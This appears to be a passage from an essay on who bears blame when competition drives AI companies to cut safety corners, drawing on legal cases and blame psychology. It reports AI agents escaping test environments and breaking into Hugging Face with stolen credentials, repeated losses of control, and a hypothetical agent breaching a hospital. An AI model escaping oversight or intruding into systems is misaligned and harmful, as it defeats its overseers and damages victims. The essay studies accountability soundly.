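Marx also recorded that in 1863 twenty-six pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, deplored the long hours that children worked but said that competition kept manufacturers from agreeing to shorten them. The firms asked for legislation, and in 1864 Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries. The AI company employees who asked the US government in 2026 for the means to slow AI research made much the same request. If the potters were right about competition, they had some excuse for the long hours until the law came, but they would have had no excuse for opposing the law.

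Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, agreed that ordinary blame fits such systems badly, but she still assigned duties. In one of her main examples, sweatshop clothing, shoppers, retailers and factory managers mostly follow accepted rules, and together they keep the workers poor. Under the "social connection model" in her *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting with others. She still reserved blame and legal liability for people who had committed identifiable wrongs.

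People who share a responsibility can have different duties, and Young suggested four considerations for deciding who should do what. The first is power, which the Pentagon's buyers have because they can change what AI companies compete to offer, and which a single chatbot subscriber almost entirely lacks. The second is privilege, because investors and highly paid engineers can give something up without hardship. The third is interest. Even the people a system harms have a part in changing it, because they understand the harm and have the strongest reason to end it. The fourth is collective ability. Employees who have already gathered 1,300 names on a statement, for example, can organise faster than strangers starting from nothing.

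In a foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that Young was too reluctant to blame. She argued that someone who has a duty to help change a system, and does nothing for years, is eventually at fault for that failure. Nussbaum seems right. An executive who could not have slowed down alone in 2023 could still have supported a rule for everyone, and it's fair to blame him if he never tried.

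### The problem of many hands

Even when one organisation plainly did something wrong, it can be hard to say who in it is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to identify who is responsible for the result. People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both responses inadequate and wanted to judge officials personally, by what they had contributed and what they knew.

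Something similar can happen in an AI laboratory. One engineer leaves a flaw in a test environment, another removes a model's safeguards to make a test realistic, a manager assigns too few people to watch, and an executive sets the deadline. None of them intends a break-in, and each may rely on the others to catch mistakes. If four people independently miss a given danger 10 per cent of the time, all four will miss it once in 10,000 times. If each is less careful because the other three are also checking, and so misses it half the time, that rises to once in 16.

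Thompson's approach would hold each of them responsible for their part, including for relaxing. Competition could explain the deadline, and perhaps the shortage of staff, but it would do little to excuse the engineer who noticed the flaw and told nobody.

### When a whole industry is careless

An American appeals court ruled in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that a company accused of carelessness could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors were no better. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale struck off New Jersey and two barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Other tugs on the same route had put into harbour. The owner of the two tugs argued that most tug owners did not supply radios.

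Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Common practice is still evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the same-position claim as a legal defence. Proof that every AI company would have skipped a safety test would establish the industry's practice, but Hand held that such a practice can itself be negligent. His ruling has limits, though, because it concerned radios that were cheap, worked, and were already supplied by one company to its tugs. Some AI precautions are similar, such as keeping logs of what agents do and paying people to read them. Others have not been invented yet, and no court can fault a company for failing to install them.

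### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, so a court in San Francisco may soon have to consider what an AI company should have foreseen. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the practices he considers risky. He sued under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so *The T.J. Hooper*, a negligence case, wouldn't decide the outcome.

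In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that:

- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their safeguards deliberately left off, in an environment with exploitable flaws.
- In the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.
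- The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.
- OpenAI has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta attributes all this to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A Darwinian would expect such a culture in a competitive industry, but Bonta treats it as a reason to hold the company liable. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). He could also point to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, when he announced that his office had secured concessions to ensure that safety "will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*,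 2025).

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and since July has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports on the incident.

If Pusateri means that other laboratories have the same problem and Bonta has sued only one, he is complaining about unfairness, but selective enforcement does not show that OpenAI did nothing wrong. If he means that the problem is excusable because it is common, he is making the tug owner's argument. Either way, his reply also counts against OpenAI, because if every laboratory had identified the challenge, OpenAI could foresee it.

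OpenAI has a better answer on the details. Its agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and the company could say that it had no way to predict that. Its responsibility may therefore depend largely on how specifically a harm has to be foreseeable. A company that tests models' hacking skills with the safeguards off has reason to expect that one of them might break into a computer, even if it cannot predict the method.

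The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter. As of early December, no ruling had been reported, and his claims remain allegations. The defendants are two OpenAI companies and a hundred unnamed "Does", placeholders that let a Californian plaintiff add people or firms later. So far Bonta has blamed the organisation but no particular person in it, a response to the problem of many hands that Thompson found inadequate.

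### How a prediction can strengthen blame

An evolutionary account of AI makes it harder for companies to claim that they could not have foreseen harm, though critics fear that it gives them an excuse. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour agents that deceive people and escape control. An executive who accepted his argument could not later claim that harm from such an agent was unforeseeable.

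A formula that Hand gave in a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), makes the effect easy to see. Let $B$ be the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

$$B < PL.$$

Suppose better monitoring would cost $2 million and prevent a break-in that would do $100 million of damage. If a developer has good reason to put the probability of a break-in at 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 million, and doing without the monitoring is defensible. If a convincing argument or a near miss then raises the probability to 5 per cent, the expected loss rises to $5 million, and doing without the monitoring is negligent, even though the developer's competitors are just as fast as before.

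A judge who wanted to know whether the precaution was worthwhile for everyone would have reason to give little weight to the sales the developer would lose to faster rivals, though the developer might want to include them in $B$. Its rivals would gain most of those sales, so society would lose much less than the company would.

A company is to blame for a harm it foresaw only if it could also have avoided it, and a Darwinian account can seem to imply that it couldn't. Whether that excuses the company depends on what it couldn't avoid. The more specific the lapse, the harder it is to attribute to competition. Perhaps no developer could have stayed out of the race to build more capable models, but it is much less plausible that competitive pressure meant no developer could have monitored its agents during a test.

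OpenAI's own statements may damage the company more than anything Hendrycks wrote, since Bonta alleges that it has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade". But if prosecutors can use a company's warnings against it, its lawyers will advise it to publish fewer of them, and the public will know less about the danger.

Disclosure laws reduce that incentive by making some of the warnings compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for a violation, including failure to follow their own frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500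 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These duties bind every large developer that does business in the two states, so none can say that obeying would give an advantage to a less scrupulous American rival. However, each developer writes its own framework and can make it weak. SB 53 also counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify on that ground. But a developer that substantially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it loosens a safeguard because of a competitor, it must say so publicly, before anyone knows whether harm will follow.

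## Whether wording changes whom people hold responsible

Critics say that the Darwinian framing shields companies from blame. Experiments could test whether it affects readers this way, but no published experiment appears to have given people an evolutionary account of AI and then asked whom they blame. Recent experiments also don't seem to have compared readers told that AI's course is inevitable with readers told that it is not. Researchers have done more work on the related habit of describing AI as if it were human, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of that work, concludes that "controlled and longitudinal research is still needed."

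The nearest test of an evolutionary explanation concerns climate change. *Wired to fail?*, an abstract for a conference in August 2026, describes a planned large randomised experiment on the popular idea that evolution left people badly equipped to deal with distant, abstract threats. Participants read that explanation, an account of successful climate campaigns or an unrelated text, then answer questions about fatalism, support for climate policies and their own intentions to act. The abstract gives no results. Even a clear result would apply only partly to AI, because the cause in this explanation is human nature, which nobody can change, whereas Hendrycks blames competition, which a law can change.

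### Accidents with and without a culprit

*How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010) reports the best-known experiments on agentless language. In one, Stanford students read about a Mrs Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. One version said she "toppled the candle", and the other said "the candle toppled". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives and described the same damage. In a later study, online participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl, where Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. They read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore".

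| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Person as subject | Object as subject | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 | 0.53 |
| Restaurant fire | 236 | Payment towards $1,500 of damage | $935 | $689 | 0.52 |
| Fire, with a panel's verdict | 179 | Payment towards $1,500 of damage | $731 | $578 | about 0.36 |
| Super Bowl | 589 | Timberlake's share of the blame | 38.8% | 30.5% | about 0.35 |

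These effects are large for such a small change in wording. In the Super Bowl study, they appeared even among people who watched the video, and even though nearly everyone already knew about the incident. People who read the agentless version attributed more of the incident to chance (43 per cent, against 34 per cent for those who read the other version).

Wording still had a much smaller effect than evidence of fault. In the second fire experiment, participants also learned that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame as 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. The highest rating raised the average payment by about $549 over the lowest, while changing the verbs raised it by $153.

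The finding has held up fairly well in English. In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated both fire experiments with a large American sample and got the original results. With Croatian students, they found a smaller effect on blame and none on the payment. FORRT's entry in a public register of replications, *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, therefore lists the outcome as "mixed". In *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) found the effect again among American undergraduates, whose judgements also depended on the race of the person in the story.

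It is less clear how much of this applies to writing about AI. Fausey and Boroditsky distinguish the contrast they studied from the one between active and passive voice. Their results therefore apply more to Hendrycks's "Some designs will spread", which doesn't imply that anyone spreads them, than to "oversight will be removed", which implies that someone removes it. Mrs Smith also appeared in both versions, so readers always had someone to blame. A reader of Hendrycks's forecast may not know which executive or official to think of, which could make the effect of agentless wording larger. But many readers already have firm opinions about AI companies, which could make it smaller.

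People may also choose their wording because of whom they already blame. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and then described it. Those who thought it was intentional were more likely to write that a person did something, and those who wrote this way were more likely to demand higher payments. Fausey and Boroditsky had earlier faced the same uncertainty about cause and effect in the records of London's Old Bailey court from 1674 to 1913. Trials whose records contain "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for "it burned", but witnesses may have chosen the first phrase because the defendant had plainly done it. A writer may likewise leave AI companies out of his sentences because he already believes competition traps them, and an editor who put them back would not change his mind.

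### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

A portrait that a French art collective had made with AI sold for $432,500 at Christie's in 2018. The auction house said it was "not the product of a human mind". In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) used the case to test whether such language changes whom people hold responsible. Some participants read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others about an AI artist that made the work. Judging by the published statistics, there were about 320 participants.

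Participants who read about an AI artist held the AI and the technologist who had created the algorithm more responsible, and the human artist who used the AI less responsible. Each difference was roughly a third of a standard deviation. Fines and awards also shifted from the artist to the technologist. These results run counter to critics' worry that talk of autonomous AI protects its developers.

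A much larger test on AI found that wording had almost no effect on whom people held responsible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles that described either chatbots or recommendation systems in human-like or plain terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by their responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The analysis covered 815 people, 97 of whom had instead read about the dangers of AI.

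One of their comparisons is close to what critics of agentless language ask for. The human-like articles called recommendation systems "smart engines which make predictions", while the plain ones described algorithms "that companies use to make predictions". Naming the companies made no detectable difference to how responsible people thought developers were, and the data favoured no effect for both technologies. But ranking three parties is a crude measure, because someone whose estimate of the developer's share of the blame rises from 40 to 90 per cent may rank the developer first both times.

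Participants in the two studies also judged different things. Epstein's participants judged the case they had just read about, as Fausey and Boroditsky's did. Hou's participants read general articles and then judged unrelated incidents. If that is why the results differ, Hendrycks's general forecasts will do little to change whom people blame for a particular failure. A company's own account of that failure could do more, because readers will use that account to judge the company.

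Leaving people out of a story may affect whom readers hold responsible more than the choice of verb does. In the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed a human user less when the story also included a developer, though their view of the AI hardly changed. Even when the AI played the leading part, participants who had been told about a developer still held the developer causally responsible.

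When people assign part of the blame for an accident to a machine, someone else has to pay for that share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors divide the fault for an accident twice, first with the AI system as one of the parties and then without it. The study's benchmark is that the company deploying the AI should take on the machine's whole share, as an employer answers for an employee. It calls any shortfall "blame leakage", because the rest falls on users or victims. One juror reasoned that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Such a split leaves the company with less than the benchmark requires, even if it sounds fair.

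### Metaphors for crime and markets

"Natural selection" is also a metaphor when applied to companies, and psychologists disagree about how much metaphors influence people's reasoning. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported five experiments about crime in an imaginary city. Participants read that crime was either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it, followed by the same statistics. Readers of the beast version were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, by a little under 20 percentage points in the first experiment. Readers of the virus version more often proposed dealing with causes such as poverty.

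In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues published four follow-up experiments that added a version without the metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphor on which policies people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had changed since their first experiments, and that one of the listed policies did not clearly belong to either side. Once they allowed for this, they found the effect again. Their reply is reasonable, but the effect is a poor basis for a theory of AI politics because it depends on the year and on how researchers sort the responses.

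Stock-market commentary is a closer parallel to AI forecasts because it also describes the combined result of many people's decisions. In 2007, Michael Morris and colleagues compared two kinds of metaphor used in such commentary. Agent metaphors describe prices as acting on purpose, as when an index "climbs" or "fights its way up". Object metaphors describe them as things moved by outside forces, as when an index "drops off a cliff". People who read agent metaphors were more likely to expect the day's trend to continue.

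If this effect carries over to AI, describing AI as striving, spreading and adapting could make its advance look more certain than a plain list of product releases would. That would support the critics' claim that such accounts make outcomes seem inevitable. But the experiment did not measure blame, and the effect may not carry over, because an investor guessing tomorrow's prices has far less information than someone who can look up what companies and legislators are doing.

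### Making the best of what seems certain

People who believe something is coming may start to like it. Before the 2000 American presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost gave people different estimates of how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. The more likely a candidate's victory seemed, the more desirable people rated it, even if they supported his opponent. The ratings of people who did not much care who won changed little.

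In 2018 Kristin Laurin published three field studies of how attitudes shift when an expected change arrives. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favorably just after it took effect than just before. Ontarians shifted in the same way on a ban on smoking in certain places, as did Americans on Donald Trump's presidency. Since all these people already knew the change was coming, its arrival must have affected their attitudes in a way that expecting it had not. Reading essays about AI in the 2030s may therefore do less to reconcile people to AI than having it installed at work.

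An earlier experiment by Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons is more useful here because it varied how certain a change was. Participants who read that a lower speed limit would definitely take effect were more favourable to it than a comparison group. Those who read that it would probably take effect, but that legislators could still stop it, were more hostile to it than the comparison group.

This is almost exactly the difference between unconditional and conditional inevitability. If people respond to claims about AI as they do to speed limits, Mechanize's claim that the future "is already written" should encourage them to accept that future, while Hendrycks's forecast should provoke opposition, so long as readers notice his conditions. The headlines that drop those conditions would then do harm by encouraging acceptance instead. But a speed limit is a minor restriction that a government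 imposes on purpose, and nobody knows whether people respond the same way to a danger that might kill them.

Experiments offer little evidence that deterministic messages change what people do. In a typical experiment, participants read a passage arguing that free will is an illusion, and researchers then measure whether they cheat, help others or want offenders punished. Genschow and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, combined 145 such experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The messages weakened belief in free will and strengthened belief in determinism, but the analysis found no evidence that they affected behaviour or moral judgements.

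One failed replication also shows that what people say they believe can change without a change in their behavior. In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, a passage against free will lowered readers' belief in it by 0.20 to 0.33 standard deviations, much as in the original study. The replication did not reproduce the original finding that such readers slow down less after making a mistake. These experiments concern free will in general, and someone who doubts free will may still think that Congress can pass a law. But the result is relevant to research on AI wording because many of those studies measure only what people say they believe.

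### Whether warnings discourage readers

Evolutionary accounts of AI are warnings, and a warning may move people to act even if its wording is fatalistic. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's threat to humanity's survival, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which worried people more than catastrophe throughout.

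Only one result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, headlines about catastrophe lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of 10. The drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not replicate it. Together, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. The critics' complaint, however, is that readers overlook the people who make the decisions, and a reader can worry about lost jobs without thinking of an employer.

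Hou and colleagues come closer to that complaint with a text on the dangers of AI that they gave to 97 participants. It compared AI's potential with the power of nuclear weapons and called for immediate measures. After reading it, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if views about society had changed than if they had not (a Bayes factor of 147,000). There was mild evidence that the text did not change how responsible participants held developers and users, with the data 3.3 and 4.8 times more probable if it had no effect. The sample was small, and the study compared participants only with their own earlier answers. Still, the result suggests that people can become much more alarmed about AI without holding developers or users less responsible.

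Warnings about a race need not make people want to race either. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 survey of American opinion, tested several messages about competition with China. Most had little effect, except for one about the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. In April 2026, most voters in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These results don't show how generals and chief executives react to the same messages.

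However, a message can alarm people without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot connect with their own lives. They work for campaigning and policy organisations that want to know which messages succeed, which gives them a reason to be accurate but also a reason to find that some message works. On their evidence, a Darwinian forecast of human displacement would fail to mobilise people mainly because it is remote, and naming a chief executive would not make it less so.

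The public does not seem resigned. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 84 per cent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. A majority supported government oversight in all eight versions of another question, with support ranging from 59 to 78 per cent. The versions proposed different policies, so this was not a clean test of wording.

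The choices on offer made more difference. When people could either ban a local data centre or accept one with no AI rules, 57 per cent chose the ban, but only 38 per cent did when the data centre came with safety rules. Presenting surrender and prohibition as the only options may therefore affect what people support more than an account's verbs do. Positive messages can also affect support. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment lowered support for regulating AI.

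### Individual and system frames

Critics of the Darwinian framing want writers to name the people who decide, but naming individuals can also hide the system they work within. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein distinguished an "i-frame", which treats a social problem as the sum of individuals' choices, from an "s-frame", which covers the rules and incentives under which they choose. They argued in 2022 that behavioural researchers, themselves included, had concentrated on individuals for too long, and that companies had encouraged this focus. BP, for instance, promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which drew drivers' attention to their own habits rather than to the price of oil or the law.

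An experiment by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein supports part of the argument. When people could choose a nudge that enrolled households in green electricity by default, fewer supported a carbon tax, although the nudge would achieve much less than the tax. Telling people how little the nudge would achieve reduced this effect. They had apparently hoped that the cheap measure would be enough.

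In AI, dismissing a chief executive might be the easy measure that takes the place of a new rule. Readers who learn that one man cancelled a safety test may be satisfied when he leaves and ask for nothing more, so defenders of structural explanation could fairly cite Chater and Loewenstein. But the individuals in the carbon example are consumers with almost no power over the system, whereas critics of the AI industry name executives who lobby for its rules and officials who write them. A report that Pete Hegseth changed the Pentagon's contract terms, for example, describes both an individual and the system.

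Naming people in office may have another drawback. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, conclude that politicising AI reduces the issue's potential to mobilise people. An article that blames a president for unsafe AI may please his opponents but alienate his supporters, many of whom would otherwise have backed the same safety law as his opponents.

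### An experiment that would decide the matter

A good experiment would give everyone the same facts about one incident. Suppose that the chief executive of an AI company cancels the overnight monitoring of its agents so as to release a product before two rivals do. One night an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to postpone 200 operations. After reading this, each participant would see one of three explanations, chosen at random:

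- **Darwinian.** "In this market, developers that monitor less grow faster and cautious ones die out. Selection worked against monitoring."
- **Incentive.** "Monitoring cost money and delayed the product, and developers that monitored less were winning customers."
- **Named decision.** "The chief executive weighed the cost of monitoring against the customers the company might lose, and chose to cancel it."

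Every group must read the same facts. If only the last group learned that a chief executive had cancelled the monitoring, it would naturally blame him more, but this would show only that people cannot blame someone they have never heard of. A separate experiment could leave him out of the Darwinian version, since real forecasts often omit such people, and measure how the omission affects blame. Half of each group should also read that a law could require every developer to monitor its agents, to test whether stating the condition is enough to prevent fatalism.

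Participants would then rate, on separate scales, how much they blamed the chief executive, the company, its rivals, legislators and the AI, so that blaming one did not force them to excuse another. They would also say how avoidable the incident was and whether they supported penalties for this company and a monitoring law for all companies. The study would ask about the law because support for it is a rough measure of forward-looking responsibility and can rise while blame falls. Finally, participants could write to a legislator, and a week later the researchers would ask them who had cancelled the monitoring.

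The sample would have to be large. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+1.28)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{21}{d^2}$$

people. An effect as large as the one in the first napkin experiment would need only about 75 in each group. An effect of 0.2 would need 525, and one of 0.1 would need 2,100, or 6,300 people for the three versions. That is affordable, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. It would take more people still to find out whether the sentence about a law changes the effect of the wording.

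| Blame for the chief executive under Darwinian wording, compared with named-decision wording | Support for a monitoring law | Who would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | The critics: the wording excuses people and discourages remedies |
| Lower | The same or higher | The defenders, mostly: readers turn from the person to the rules |
| The same | Lower | The critics on fatalism, but not on blame |
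| The same | The same | Neither: the choice of wording matters little |

The incentive version would show whether evolutionary wording in particular lowers blame. If the incentive version lowered blame as much as the Darwinian one, critics would have to object to every explanation that mentions competition, including many of their own. The most likely result is a small drop in blame and little change in support for a law, but this is a guess based on existing evidence from stories about napkins, paintings and speed limits.

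Even a clear result would not settle how much blame the chief executive deserves. If competition did limit his choices, readers who blame him less after learning this may be judging him more accurately. The experiment would also be worth repeating with people who work at AI companies and in legislators' offices. They are few and hard to recruit, but if an executive who was about to keep the monitoring on reads a Darwinian account and concludes that nothing can be done, that may matter more than a thousand members of the public concluding the same.
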